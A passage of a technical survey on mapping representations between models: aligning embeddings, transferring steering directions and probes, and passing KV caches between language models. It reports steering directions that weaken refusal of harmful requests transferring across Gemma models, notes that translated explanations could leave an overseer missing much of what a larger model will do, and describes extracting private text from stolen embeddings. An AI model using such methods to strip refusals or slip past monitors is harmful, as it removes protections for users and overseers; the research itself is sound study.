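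The experiments fit this explanation. Unrestricted linear maps and small neural networks brought image vectors closer to their targets than the rotation did, but the rotation was more accurate when Gupta and colleagues used A's translated texts to classify B's images. They also report that the rotation was best for classifying A's translated images with A's translated texts, but this is weak evidence about B, because rotating both sets of vectors together leaves their dot products unchanged. Apart from the effect of the averages, any rotation, even a random one, would preserve A's accuracy. In the main text they report that the rotation gives the highest cosine for texts, but in an appendix they report that the freer maps do.

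### Do the rotations agree with one another?

The fitting doesn't require rotations between different pairs of models to be consistent, so Gupta and colleagues could test whether they are. Two rotations fitted in opposite directions on the same pairs are exact inverses, so for the round-trip test they fitted the outward and return maps on separately drawn random selections, each containing 95 percent of the training pairs. After a round trip, classification accuracy was almost the same as model A's own. This is a mild test because the two selections share most of their pairs, so the result mainly shows that small changes in the data don't disturb the fit.

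Path consistency is a stronger test. It compares a rotation fitted directly from model A to model C with the product of two others, one fitted from A to B and one from B to C. Nothing in the fitting forces the two results to be equal. Rotations never enlarge an error, so the error after two steps can't exceed the sum of the errors of the separate steps, but it could come close to that sum. In practice, the two-step route performed almost as well as the direct map for every trio of models, and sometimes better. Two models that nobody has calibrated together can therefore be connected through a third, at least for recognising classes.

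### Moving steering directions and probes between language models

Within language models, researchers often translate a single direction instead of a whole state. A steering direction is a vector that makes some behaviour more likely when added to a model's running vector. Researchers commonly find it by averaging the model's states on examples of the behaviour and subtracting the average on examples without it. Because this direction is a difference between two average states, the constant b in an affine map T(h) = Wh + b cancels, giving T(h₁) − T(h₂) = W(h₁ − h₂).

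A probe is a simple classifier that detects something in a model's states. Using A's probe on B requires the reverse map, which translates B's states into A's space so that the probe can be applied there. The classifier experiments above did this with linear probes.

*Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (Lee, Weber and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to transfer steering directions between models without running either one to collect paired states. A language model stores one output vector for each token and scores the token by the dot product of that vector with the final running vector. Adding a token's output vector to the running vector therefore makes the token more likely. Since each layer adds to the running vector, a change in an earlier layer can persist to the end. If the output vectors of two models correspond, a map between them might also translate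 steering directions.

A least-squares map fitted on the output vectors of 100,000 tokens moved directions for behaviours such as refusing requests and flattering the user from Llama 3 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters into the 8-billion-parameter version. In most cases, strengthening a transferred direction changed the larger model's answers much as strengthening its own direction did. In the older GPT-2 family, transferred directions usually reduced toxic text about as well as the model's own.

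A more direct method fits the map on the models' internal states. Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, propose that an affine map connects models that share a tokeniser (the component that splits text into tokens) and similar training data. They fitted such maps between the Gemma 2 base models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, using ten million tokens of text. A direction that weakens refusal of harmful requests had the same effect after transfer as one found in the receiving model, both from the small model to the large one and from large to small. The refusal scores are averages over only 15 responses at each strength. On broader multiple-choice tests of the larger model, transferred directions and directions found in that model had highly correlated effects for most tasks. As written, their formula also adds the map's constant shift to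 each direction, which is unnecessary, as the subtraction above shows.

Bello and colleagues explain these results by a universal set of features that every model stores in its own coordinates. Their direct evidence for this is weaker than the steering results and comes from sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a model's activations as a few active features from a large learned dictionary. They used a linear map to predict the small Gemma model's dictionary from the large one's, each with 16,384 features. The remaining error had a norm of about 114. If every feature direction has length 1, as is usual, the norm of the whole dictionary is √16,384 = 128. Predicting it from 3,584 columns of unrelated random numbers would then leave an error of about 113, so the reported fit would be about as good as chance. Random matrices did give larger errors in their comparison, but such errors also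 depend on how large the matrices' entries are.

The largest models in these experiments appear in a study of how to shorten reasoning. Language models that reason in writing before they answer often recheck their work without changing the result. Vitenko (2026), in *VERS*, built a steering direction that discourages this in Qwen3-1.7B, a model with 1.7 billion parameters. One network turns an internal state into a written explanation, and another rebuilds the state from the text. At 35 points in one solved problem where the model was about to express doubt, Vitenko edited the explanation to predict that the solution would continue instead. The steering direction is the average difference between the states rebuilt from the edited and original explanations.

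Affine maps fitted by ridge regression transferred the direction to Qwen3 models with 8, 30 and 235 billion parameters. On 400 mathematics questions, the transferred direction shortened their output by 31.9, 30.2 and 35.1 percent, compared with 30.2 percent in the original model. The larger models' accuracy fell by less than one percentage point, but they had already been answering almost every question correctly. On harder competition problems, their accuracy fell by 3.2 to 5.6 points.

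Random directions sent through the same maps made answers slightly longer, so the maps alone don't explain the savings. Another control comes closer to measuring how much of the savings is lost in translation. Vitenko also built directions without written explanations, by subtracting average states before a paragraph of doubt from average states before an ordinary paragraph. For the 8-billion-parameter model, a direction built from its own states saved 26.7 percent, and one translated from the smallest model saved 22.0 percent, about four fifths as much. The maps don't supply the right steering strength, which Vitenko tuned separately for each model, and the best setting for the largest model was twice that for the two middle ones. These results leave open whether successful steering shows that two models hold the same content.

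### Reading a larger model through a smaller one's explainer

Training the explainer for the smallest model took about 900,000 text positions, so reusing it on larger models would save a lot of work. Vitenko tried this on the models with 8 and 30 billion parameters. One affine map converted the larger model's state into the smallest model's space. The explainer turned it into text and rebuilt a state from the text, and a second affine map converted the result back into the larger model's space. On 10,000 states from web pages and chats, the rebuilt vectors explained 0.334 of the variance for the 8-billion-parameter model and 0.386 for the 30-billion-parameter one. The explainer reached 0.632 on the smallest model, for which it was trained. All three figures ignore differences in vector length.

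Without the explainer, the two maps reached 0.584 and 0.686, so they lost 0.416 and 0.314 of the variance. Adding the explainer lost another 0.250 and 0.300. By this count, the maps account for about 60 percent of the loss in the 8-billion-parameter model and about half in the other, although Vitenko cites the maps' scores to attribute most of the loss to the step through text. Multiplying the maps' score by the explainer's score on its own model gives 0.37 and 0.43, slightly above the measured results. This rough calculation suggests that the explainer handles translated states almost as well as its own model's states, and that the two losses simply compound.

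At about 964 paragraph breaks per model, the small and large models had read the same text but differed in how likely they were to express doubt next. If the translated explanations carried information specific to the larger model, differences between the two models' explanations should track these differences in behaviour. They did so only weakly, with rank correlations between 0.09 and 0.19 for the 8-billion-parameter model and between 0.07 and 0.12 for the 30-billion-parameter one. The explanations mostly described the text that both models had read, so an overseer who used them to monitor a larger model could get a plausible account of the input while missing much of what the larger model was about to do differently.

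### When linear maps fail

Comparing errors on training pairs and new inputs helps to show why a linear translation is poor. If the map fits its training pairs well but fails on new inputs, it has too few pairs or too much freedom, and restricting it to a rotation or adding a ridge penalty may help. If it fits even the training pairs badly, the relation may be curved. A nonlinear map that does better on new inputs would support this. If flexible maps also fail with plenty of data, A's vector probably lacks information that B's contains.

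The choice of layers can also cause problems. Layers at different depths can represent different features, so Bello and colleagues match layers at a similar fraction of each model's depth, as does Vitenko. In a small test on the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, steering worked about equally well at layers 22 to 30 but was too weak at layer 18.

Even models from one family don't always correspond closely. To compare models without fitting a map, Lee and colleagues calculated the cosine between each pair of token vectors within a model, using 20,000 tokens, and correlated these cosines across models. The correlations were high for most of the Llama 3 and GPT-2 models but low for Gemma 2. In the larger Llama 3 models, which have separate input and output vectors for each token, only the output vectors matched those of other models. Some tokens had vectors with no resemblance between models,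 possibly because these tokens almost never occur in the training text and their vectors still hold random starting values, which a map fitted on other tokens could not predict.

However, a low correlation doesn't rule out a useful linear map. These tables compare angles, which a linear map can change. Bello and colleagues succeeded with linear maps between the internal states of two Gemma 2 models, though they acknowledge that a concurrent study by Oozeer and colleagues found mixed or negative results for affine maps and relied mainly on a nonlinear map.

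All the successful transfers of steering directions described here took place within a single family of models. The first problem in transferring between families is matching the models' states. Models with different tokenisers split the same sentence at different places, so a state in one model may have no exact counterpart in the other. Without those counterparts, X and Y have no matching rows to which any map can be fitted.

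## Can a translation be learned without shared inputs?

Suppose someone has a million vectors from system A and a million from system B, but the two systems processed different texts. The methods of the previous section can't be used, because they need paired vectors. The vectors also have no labels, and each system's coordinates are largely arbitrary. But each set still forms a cloud with dense regions at particular distances from one another. If A and B arrange the same kinds of text in much the same way, A's cloud is roughly a rotated copy of B's, and the rotation that aligns them may be the right translation.

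### Why symmetry matters

Suppose A and B each place four inputs at the corners of a square with sides of length 2. Every corner lies 2 from two of the others and about 2.8 from the third, so distances can't distinguish one corner from another. Of the 24 ways to match A's corners with B's, eight preserve every distance (four rotations and four reflections). Only one of those eight is correct, and no method that uses shape alone can identify it.

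Now suppose A places the inputs at (0, 0), (4, 0), (5, 3) and (0, 2), and B's shape is a rotated copy. The six distances between the corners are all different: 2, 3.2, 4, 4.5, 5.1 and 5.8. The corner in B that lies 2, 4 and 5.8 from the others must be the one A places at (0, 0), and the same reasoning identifies the other three. Only one of the 24 matchings preserves the distances, and the Procrustes formula then gives the rotation.

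Real clouds never match exactly, so a slight irregularity isn't enough to identify the right matching. If the quadrilateral were almost a square and B's distances differed from A's by 15 percent, a wrong matching could easily fit better than the right one.

Density can also break a symmetry. In the first section's example, swapping cats and dogs left B's distribution unchanged only because they were equally common. With two cats for every dog, the same swap would put the large cluster where the small one belongs. Comparing densities works only if both sets contain a similar mix of inputs. If A's set were mostly cats and B's mostly dogs, the frequencies would favour the wrong map.

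Even when a single best fit exists, it is hard to find. There are about 2.7 × 10³² ways to match thirty landmarks in one cloud with thirty in another, so a program can't try them all and may return a poor match.

Researchers first solved the problem for word vectors in different languages. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026), a review, describes a method that compares sorted lists of similarities between words and finds an alignment even for English and Finnish. Dar (2025) points out in *mini-vec2vec* that words are easier to align than whole texts, because two vocabularies are fairly small, closed lists and most words in one have a counterpart in the other.

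### How vec2vec works

*Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced vec2vec, a method for translating text embeddings. An embedding here is the single vector that an encoder produces for a whole text, usually so that a search engine can compare texts. Because each text has only one vector, it doesn't matter if two encoders split the text into different tokens. The experiments don't cover the harder case of the running states inside a language model, which have one vector per token.

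vec2vec has an input adapter for each system, which converts its vectors into a shared space, a network in that space that both systems use, and an output adapter for each system, which converts the result into that system's coordinates. To translate from A to B, a vector passes through A's input adapter, the shared network and B's output adapter. All these parts are small nonlinear networks that train together on four losses. Write F for the translation from A to B and G for the translation from B to A.

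The adversarial loss makes the translated vectors resemble B's real ones. A separate network, the discriminator, learns to tell the two apart, while vec2vec is trained to make it fail. Training against further discriminators in the shared space moves the vectors from A and B towards a single distribution. This loss constrains only the overall distribution of the vectors, so a map that swapped two topics could still satisfy it.

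The reconstruction loss penalises any difference between a vector from A and the result of mapping it into the shared space and back to A, which discourages the adapters from discarding information. The round-trip loss, ‖G(F(x)) − x‖², likewise discourages the translations from discarding information, but a perfect round trip doesn't guarantee that the map is the right one.

The geometry-preserving loss compares dot products before and after translation. For every pair of vectors in a batch, it adds

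(xᵢ·xⱼ − F(xᵢ)·F(xⱼ))².

If this were zero for every pair, F would preserve all lengths and angles, so it would act as an orthogonal map on these vectors. The loss therefore pushes a flexible nonlinear network towards a rotation. Combined with the adversarial loss, it reduces the task to the quadrilateral problem of finding the rotation of A's cloud that reproduces B's.

### What vec2vec recovers

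Jha and colleagues trained translators between five text encoders (gtr, e5, gte, stella and granite) with 109 to 278 million parameters. Each translator learned from two non-overlapping sets of a million short passages from Natural Questions, a collection of search queries and answers from Wikipedia. To test a translator, they encoded 8,192 new texts with both systems, shuffled one set, and counted how often a translated vector was closer to its correct partner than to any other vector in that set.

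The best translator, from stella to gte, reached an average cosine of 0.92 with the correct vectors and matched all 8,192 texts. But stella, gte and e5 all build on BERT, an older model, and probably inherited much of its coordinate system. Their vectors already match almost perfectly without translation. Translation between encoders with different base models is a better test, as the table of matching rates shows.

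| Test texts | Different base, translated | Different base, untranslated | Same base, translated | Same base, untranslated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,192 from Natural Questions | 0.82–1.00 | 0.00 | 0.99–1.00 | 0.99–1.00 |
| 800 tweets | 0.53–1.00 | 0.00 | 0.91–1.00 | 0.89–1.00 |
| 8,192 medical records | 0.01–0.60 | 0.00 | 0.46–1.00 | 0.59–1.00 |

The first row is strong evidence that shape alone can identify a translation between text encoders. Results on medical records, which the translators hadn't trained on, are much weaker. The records can be told apart before translation, when e5 vectors are correctly matched to their partners in gte's space 98 percent of the time. After translation, this falls to 60 percent, so the translator lost detail that the original vectors contained. Even so, the correct record ranked far above the middle of the list on average for every pair of encoders.

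This failure does not show in the cosines. Between encoders with different bases, they ranged from 0.74 to 0.87 on Natural Questions and from 0.66 to 0.85 on medical records. On Natural Questions, a baseline that tried to pair A's and B's vectors for the same texts also reached a cosine of 0.85 from gtr to gte, yet it ranked the correct text no better than chance. A large common component inflates these cosines, as in the first section's example.

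Translation to and from CLIP, the image-text model, was also unreliable, although the test used only its vectors for text. Matching rates ranged from 0.00 to 0.35 for translation into CLIP's space and from 0.00 to 0.72 for translation out of it.

To test whether vec2vec needs all its losses, Jha and colleagues removed parts of it for the pair gte and gtr. Removing any one of the geometry-preserving loss, the round-trip loss or the discriminators in the shared space cut the matching rate from 0.91 to 0.00. Skipping the tuning of the training settings had the same effect. These results may exaggerate how essential each part is, because this kind of training often fails from an unlucky start and each variant was apparently trained only once. The paper reports nine extra models in total, for five such variants and four tests with less data. In the tests with less data, 50,000 vectors from gte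 still gave a matching rate of 0.81, but 10,000 gave 0.01.

Someone who steals a database of embeddings, without the texts or the encoder, could extract private information by translating the embeddings into a known encoder's space. Jha and colleagues extracted some information this way from up to 80 percent of a sample of company emails.

### A linear alternative

Dar's mini-vec2vec replaces adversarial training with a direct search for landmarks:

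1. Subtract each set's average vector and scale every vector to length 1.
2. Divide each set into 20 clusters of nearby vectors, and tabulate the cosines between the cluster centres.
3. Match A's centres with B's so that the two tables agree as closely as possible. This is the quadrilateral problem with 20 corners.
4. Repeat the clustering and matching 30 times, because any single attempt may go wrong.
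5. Use all 600 matched centres as anchors, and describe every vector by its similarity to each of them. Pair each vector from A with the average of the 50 vectors from B that have the most similar descriptions. These are pseudo-pairs, since the texts behind them are only alike.
6. Fit a rotation to the pseudo-pairs with the Procrustes formula.
7. Translate a sample of A's vectors, pair each one with the average of its 50 nearest neighbours in B, fit a new rotation, and average it with the old one. Repeat this many times, then make one last correction using 500 larger-scale landmarks.

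Averaging rotations doesn't give an exact rotation, so the final map is linear and only approximately orthogonal.

With about 26,000 texts per encoder, Dar obtained matching rates between 0.96 and 1.00 for all 20 translations among the same five encoders. The improvement over vec2vec was largest between e5 and gtr, where vec2vec had been weakest. Repeated runs gave nearly identical results. Each run took less than ten minutes on an ordinary processor, whereas one vec2vec model took between one and seven days on a graphics processor. The one exception to the good results was the pair gtr and gte, for which the search with 20 clusters often produced a worse map that still matched about 90 percent of texts. Using 30 clusters made this rare.

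Dar's cosines are more informative than vec2vec's because Dar removes the average vector first. The final cosines were between 0.49 and 0.71. Even if the translated vectors had the best possible length, a cosine of 0.49 would leave about three quarters of the target's squared length unexplained, and 0.71 would leave half. So although the translation identifies the right text almost every time, it doesn't reproduce that text's vector. Some of this shortfall may come from limiting the map to near-rotations, but Dar doesn't report how well a rotation fitted on true pairs would do.

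Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone*, independently compared the two methods on ten pairs of text encoders, using the Natural Questions dataset. They measured the fraction of wrong candidates that lie closer to the translated vector than the right one. On this measure, where 0 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, mini-vec2vec scored 0.0003 and vec2vec scored 0.41. Jha and colleagues had much better results with vec2vec on the same dataset. The worst average rank they reported between text encoders corresponds to about 0.0005. They acknowledge that training is unstable and that they kept the best of several starts, which may explain much of the difference.

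Schnaus and colleagues also built their own version, GeoWarP, which uses a stronger search to match the cluster centres. On gtr and gte, the pair Dar had trouble with, changing the search lowered the error before refinement from 0.070 to 0.000. The two clouds contained enough information to identify the map, but the weaker search had failed to find it.

### Rotating one cloud directly

Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and Liu (2026), in *Unsupervised Latent Space Alignment with Hyperspherical Geodesic Matching*, avoid clusters altogether. They scale all vectors to length 1, so that both clouds lie on a sphere, and look for the orthogonal map R with the highest average overlap:

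J(R) = average over all pairs of exp(−θ² / 2σ²),

where θ is the angle between a rotated vector from A and a vector from B. The width σ determines which pairs count. The search starts at about σ = 4, where even opposite vectors count 73 percent as much as identical ones, and narrows to about 0.1, where vectors 17 degrees apart count about 1 percent. It therefore aligns the broad outlines first and the details later.

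With this order, the search can settle on the wrong rotation early and be unable to leave it as σ shrinks, because a cloud may look symmetrical in outline even if its details aren't. Narayanaswamy and colleagues therefore restarted the search from 50 random rotations and kept the result with the highest score.

They tested the method by stitching together pairs of identical image classifiers that had been trained separately. Accuracy was 96.6 percent on handwritten digits, compared with 96.8 percent for a rotation fitted on 1,024 true pairs. On CIFAR-10, a set of pictures in ten categories, it was 72.8 percent compared with 73.5, and on CIFAR-100 it was 31.2 compared with 34.5. This task was easier than Jha and colleagues' because both networks had apparently processed the same 1,024 images, so every vector had an exact counterpart, even though the method did not use the pairing.

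Finding a good alignment took about an hour. Narayanaswamy and colleagues call the method "highly unstable" because small changes to its settings could greatly change the result. The method often still needed paired anchors for CLIP and for English and French word vectors. They suggest that it is more likely to succeed when a space has less symmetry, which fits the example of the square, but they didn't measure the symmetry of these spaces.

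Their overlap score can also indicate private content. They trained a digit classifier on every digit except zero and used paired anchors to align it with an ordinary one. The ordinary network's vectors for zeros overlapped unusually little with the other network's cloud.

### Pictures, captions and cells

Schnaus and colleagues tried GeoWarP on seven vision models and three language models. They gave the vision models half the pictures in a captioned collection and the language models the captions for the other half. With GeoWarP, on average, 15.4 percent of the wrong captions were closer to a translated picture than the right caption was. The average was 22.3 percent for mini-vec2vec, and vec2vec was generally near chance. In a test set of about 40,500 pictures, 15.4 percent is about 6,200 wrong captions. For CLIP, which learned from 400 million pairs, it would be about 24 captions.

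Such a translation can still identify broad categories. It sorted pictures into the ten CIFAR-10 categories with 47 percent accuracy, compared with 10 percent for guessing. This is consistent with Koepke and colleagues' finding that vision and language models share broad categories more than fine detail. When the pictures and captions came from different collections, the average error rose from 15.4 to 23.6 percent, mostly because of one way of encoding longer captions.

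Results in other fields varied widely. The average error was 3 percent between brain scans of different people and 9 percent between two kinds of measurement on blood cells. Translations between microscope images of tissue and MRI or CT scans were no better than chance. Across pairs from seven fields, CKA accounted for 69 percent of the variation in error, so the method worked best where the two geometries were similar. But calculating CKA requires paired inputs, and Schnaus and colleagues acknowledge that they can't yet reliably predict whether the method will work without using such pairs.

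The overlap score is a partial check. For narrow widths, Narayanaswamy and colleagues found that their highest-scoring rotations also gave the most accurate combined networks. The score can therefore help choose among several attempts on one pair of systems, but all eight matchings of the square would score the same.

A few true pairs can improve the map, and pairs kept out of the fitting can reveal a wrong one. With up to 20 pairs of pictures and captions, GeoWarP's error was 14 to 28 times lower than that of the best competing method given the same pairs. Most competing methods needed 100 to 500 pairs to match what GeoWarP achieved with none. With 1,000 pairs, an ordinary fitted rotation did nearly as well as GeoWarP. A few pairs matter even more for sparse autoencoder features, where matching distributions fails without them.

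## How can one language model use another's internal state directly?

A text embedding is a single vector, which holds too little information for a second language model to continue the first one's work. When a language model generates text, it uses a much larger record of the text it has already processed, called the KV cache. Several research groups have built adapters that convert one model's KV cache into a form another model can use, so that the second model can use a text that only the first has processed.

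### What a KV cache holds

At each layer, a transformer computes three vectors from every token's running state: a query, a key and a value. When the model processes a new token, an attention head compares that token's query q with the key kᵢ of every token so far and returns a weighted average of their values vᵢ:

output = Σ wᵢvᵢ, with wᵢ = exp(q·kᵢ/√d) / Σⱼ exp(q·kⱼ/√d),

where d is the number of dimensions in a key. Later tokens never alter the keys and values of earlier ones, so the model stores them instead of recomputing them. Several heads often share one set of keys and values, called a KV group. Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, has 36 layers of 8 groups, and its keys and values have 128 dimensions each. It therefore stores 73,728 numbers for every token.

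New tokens get all their information about earlier text through this cache. Writing suitable entries into it can therefore give a model the content of a text it never processed, without changing any weights. The formula works for any number of entries, so a translated cache can go in front of the receiver's own. A written message is slower, because the sender has to generate it one token at a time and the receiver then has to process it.

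But the entries must be in the receiver's coordinates. Suppose the receiver's query is (3, 0) and its keys for two tokens would be (1, 0) and (0, 1). Ignoring the factor √d, the scores are 3 and 0, and the first token gets 95 percent of the weight. If the sender keeps its two coordinates in the opposite order, its keys for the same tokens are (0, 1) and (1, 0), and the receiver gives 95 percent of the weight to the second token instead.

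In *Latent Space Communication via K-V Cache Alignment*, Dery, Yahav and colleagues (2026) tested two models of 200 million parameters that differed only in their random starting values. When one model continued a text from the other's unconverted cache, its average loss per token rose from 3.09 to 4.94, so it gave the correct next token roughly a sixth of its usual probability. A trained linear map brought the loss back to 3.09, but it needed an intermediate space several times larger than the cache.

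### One transfer, step by step

The adapter that Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built in *See What I See, Know What I Think* works as follows:

1. The sender reads the source text and stores its cache. It writes nothing.
2. The adapter removes position from the keys. These models record word order by rotating each key through an angle that depends on its place in the text, so the adapter undoes the sender's rotation. Values have no such rotation.
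3. It matches layers by relative depth. With L_S layers in the sender and L_R in the receiver, receiver layer l takes its entries from sender layer l·L_S/L_R, rounded. If the sender has 40 layers and the receiver 20, receiver layer 7 draws on sender layer 14.
4. It matches KV groups by number. If the sender has too few groups, the adapter reuses some, and if it has too many, the extra ones never reach the receiver.
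5. A small neural network converts each vector. Every receiver group has one network for keys and one for values, and a learned gate between 0 and 1 scales their output.
6. The adapter rotates the new keys according to the receiver's own convention and places all the entries in its cache.
7. The receiver reads its prompt and generates an answer. Its queries attend to the translated entries as if it had read the text itself.

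For a receiver the size of Qwen3-4B, the networks in step 5 have about 300 million weights in total.

Models with different tokenisers can also use this method. After training, the receiver gets one entry for each of the sender's tokens. Only training needs matched pairs, which Chen and colleagues take from points where both models have processed exactly the same characters. If one model splits a word as "trans" and "lation" and the other as "transl" and "ation", only the entries at the end of the word form a pair.

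In the first phase of training, both models read the same general text for 30,000 steps, and the adapter learns to minimize the squared error between its output and the receiver's own cache. In the second phase, the adapter trains for 2,000 steps to make the receiver produce worked solutions to mathematics and science questions. The receiver wrote these solutions beforehand with access to the correct answers. During this phase, the receiver can read the question in about half of the training examples and has only the translated cache in the others.

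### What each design assumes

*Cache-to-Cache* (Fu, Min and colleagues, 2025) introduced the system that most later work uses as a baseline. Both models read the same input. An adapter projects the sender's cache into the receiver's format and adds it to the receiver's own cache. Learned gates set how much is added for each head. Every ordered pair of models needs its own adapter, so ten models would need 90.

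Dery and colleagues reduce that number to 20 by giving each model one adapter into a shared space and one out of it. These adapters are small transformers that read all of a model's layers together, so nobody has to decide which layers correspond. In one test, they added a fourth model to a space that three others already shared, training its adapters with only two of the three. Translation between the new model and the one left out worked with only slightly higher loss. All the models had the same architecture and between 100 and 400 million parameters.

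Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *KV Cache Translation Across Heterogeneous Large Language Models*, argue that one conversion rule can't suit every token. They train several translators and a gating network that picks which to apply to each token. They also tested where in the receiver to insert the translation by moving a window of six translated layers up through GPT-2. The loss was highest at the two ends. Errors introduced early pass through many layers, and the receiver has few layers left to correct those introduced late.

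Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Cache Latent Space Communication between Heterogeneous Language Models*, study two models that each have half the evidence for a question. Their adapter condenses both models' caches into a small joint memory with one vector per receiver layer. Each entry in the receiver's cache then retrieves a correction from this memory, so the correction can depend on what that cache already contains. However, even a long text has to be compressed into this small memory.

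The simplest method needs no adapter. Khare (2026), in *Think Before You Speak*, takes two models with equally shaped caches, lets both read the same prompt, and averages the caches entry by entry:

fused cache = θ · sender's cache + (1 − θ) · receiver's cache.

A single number θ between 0 and 1 applies to all layers.

| Design | Does the receiver read the source text? | Must the caches have the same shape? | What needs training |
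|---|---|---|---|
| *Cache-to-Cache* | Yes | No | One adapter per ordered pair |
| Shared space (Dery and colleagues) | No | No | Two adapters per model |
| Mixture of translators (Lee, Song and colleagues) | No, only the prompt | No | Several translators per ordered pair |
| Dense transfer (Chen and colleagues) | Works either way | No | One adapter per ordered pair |
| Joint memory (Liu and colleagues) | No, it reads other evidence | No | One adapter per ordered pair |
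| Averaging (Khare) | Yes | Yes | Nothing, but someone must choose θ |

A sender can also pass on its hidden states, the running vectors. Interlat, a system by Du and colleagues, converts the sender's last-layer vectors into a form the receiver can take as input, as if they were words. This message is much smaller because it contains one vector per token instead of a key and a value for every group in every layer. In tests by Lee, Song and colleagues on Llama, Gemma and Qwen models of 3 to 4 billion parameters, Interlat averaged 39.1 percent on closed-set questions, while their own translators reached 57.6 percent.

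The same tests aren't good evidence against shared spaces. Dery and colleagues' method scored 0.0 percent in many of the pairings, even on yes-or-no questions and even when it translated a cache between two copies of Llama or two copies of Qwen. Guessing would have done better, so the version tested probably failed to train or to produce readable answers.

### Accuracy and speed compared with text

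Chen and colleagues tested all six directions between Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. The table shows the percentage of correct answers when the 8-billion-parameter model sends to the 4-billion-parameter one. The adapter's second training phase used questions like those in the first three columns (school mathematics, harder mathematics and school science), but none like those in the last two (medical exams and elementary science).

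| Message, and what the receiver reads | GSM8K | MATH-500 | ARC-Challenge | MedQA | OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No message, question | 82.4 | 44.2 | 89.2 | 47.7 | 88.0 |
| Text, question | 89.4 | 63.2 | 91.0 | 66.5 | 87.0 |
| *Cache-to-Cache*, question | 72.5 | 37.4 | 86.8 | 55.1 | 77.2 |
| Dense transfer, question | 91.8 | 83.4 | 93.0 | 66.3 | 89.6 |
| Text, no question | 28.0 | 69.4 | 23.7 | 22.9 | 23.2 |
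| *Cache-to-Cache*, no question | 0.4 | 2.4 | 10.4 | 7.2 | 10.0 |
| Dense transfer, no question | 91.4 | 81.6 | 93.6 | 64.6 | 90.0 |

When the receiver could read the question, dense transfer beat text in all six directions on the three kinds of task it had trained on, but text did better on MedQA in five of the six. Fu, Min and colleagues' system did worse here than the receiver alone on most tasks, although they report that it consistently outperforms text. With their system, the receiver also wrote much shorter answers (77 tokens on average, compared with 405 for dense transfer), which may partly explain why the system did worse in mathematics.

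When the receiver doesn't see the question, the text scores are too low to be a fair comparison. On multiple-choice tasks they are close to chance, perhaps because the sender's messages left out the answer options. When Mistral-7B wrote the messages for the same receiver, accuracy on ARC-Challenge was 75 percent. Forwarding the question would have been an even stronger baseline, since the receiver scored 89.2 percent on its own after reading it.

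Chen and colleagues estimate computation instead of measuring latency. With the question visible, dense transfer took about 8 trillion operations per question in this direction, and text took 34 trillion. The estimate omits the adapter, but applying its 300 million weights to 184 tokens adds only about 0.1 trillion. It also omits transmission, which matters more. A cache message takes up 27 to 30 megabytes and would take more than two seconds to arrive over a 100-megabit connection. A text message takes up 3 to 4 kilobytes, and a person can read it.

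Liu and colleagues measured latency in all nine pairings of Qwen3-0.6B, Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-3B as sender and receiver. They used five question-answering datasets and split the evidence for each question between the two models. Their joint memory averaged a score of 52.4, compared with 48.9 for text messages and 49.8 for LCF-X, an earlier cache method they had extended to work between different models. Text was slightly more accurate on one of the five datasets. Answers from the joint memory took 168 milliseconds on average, including 6 for the adapter, compared with 228 milliseconds for LCF-X and about 1.1 seconds for text.

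Khare's averaging raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy on OpenBookQA from 78.0 to 86.6 percent when it received the cache of Qwen3-8B, which scores 85.0 percent alone. Sending a text message instead of the cache raised it to 83.8 percent. The first token of the answer appeared after about 0.12 seconds with the cache and 1.26 seconds with text. Both methods then took about 2.4 seconds to write the answer, so the complete response came only about 1.5 times sooner with the cache. The text baseline was weak by design, because its instructions limited the sender to one sentence of background and forbade it to give the answer.

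Khare got the 86.6 percent by choosing θ on the test questions. When he instead chose it on 1,000 training questions, the best value gave 84.4 percent on the test. On ARC-Challenge, the same procedure gave 91.2 percent, the same as the larger model's own score. So averaging still helped the small model considerably, but on these two datasets it no longer beat both models.

Averaging also fails for most pairs at high θ. When Khare replaced the receiver's cache entirely, accuracy on ARC-Challenge was 83 percent when the 4-billion-parameter model received the 8-billion-parameter model's cache, 39 percent in the reverse direction, and about 24 percent, or chance, between the two smaller models. Unrelated models shouldn't have interchangeable caches, so the 83 percent suggests that something in the training of these two models, which Khare doesn't identify, links their coordinates.

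### Does the receiver use what the sender read?

A better score doesn't show that the receiver used the message, since any change to its cache might alter how it answers. In *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026) mainly study LatentMAS, a system in which copies of one model pass caches to one another, so no translation is needed. To test whether the receiver uses the message, they replace the sender's cache with the cache from another example, with zeros, or with random numbers of similar size.

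The first step was to make sure that the receiver needed the message. The sender read four invented pairs of names and code words, and the receiver had to say which name went with a given word. With the right cache, Qwen3-8B answered all 500 questions correctly in each of three runs. When the sender had read an irrelevant list, accuracy was 23 to 25 percent, about the same as guessing. With another example's cache, accuracy fell to 11 to 12 percent, because the receiver gave that example's correct answer about 64 percent of the time. This shows that the receiver was clearly reading the cache. Five models from three families showed the same pattern.

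On ordinary benchmarks, where the receiver sees the question and could solve it alone, the same swap made almost no difference. For Qwen3 models on mathematics, science and medical questions, Cheng and colleagues bounded the effect of having the right example's cache below 2.8 points, the gain claimed for LatentMAS over text. On MedQA with the 8-billion-parameter model, swapping in the wrong cache lowered the score by 0.4 points, while zeroing the cache lowered it by 14.7. Comparing the real cache only with zeros would have made the sender's thoughts appear to provide a large benefit.

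Replacing a message with zeros is not equivalent to removing it. A key of all zeros has a dot product of 0 with every query, and exp(0) is 1, so the entry still takes a share of the attention and contributes a value of all zeros. The swapped cache is a better control because it looks exactly like a real message.

Cheng and colleagues also ran their test on two other released systems. KVComm, which passes on selected layers, transferred some of the sender's private information. They detected no example-specific transfer with *Cache-to-Cache*. Its designers assumed that both models would read the input, so this test goes beyond its intended use. Still, the result fits the near-zero scores that Chen and colleagues report for *Cache-to-Cache* when the receiver had no question.

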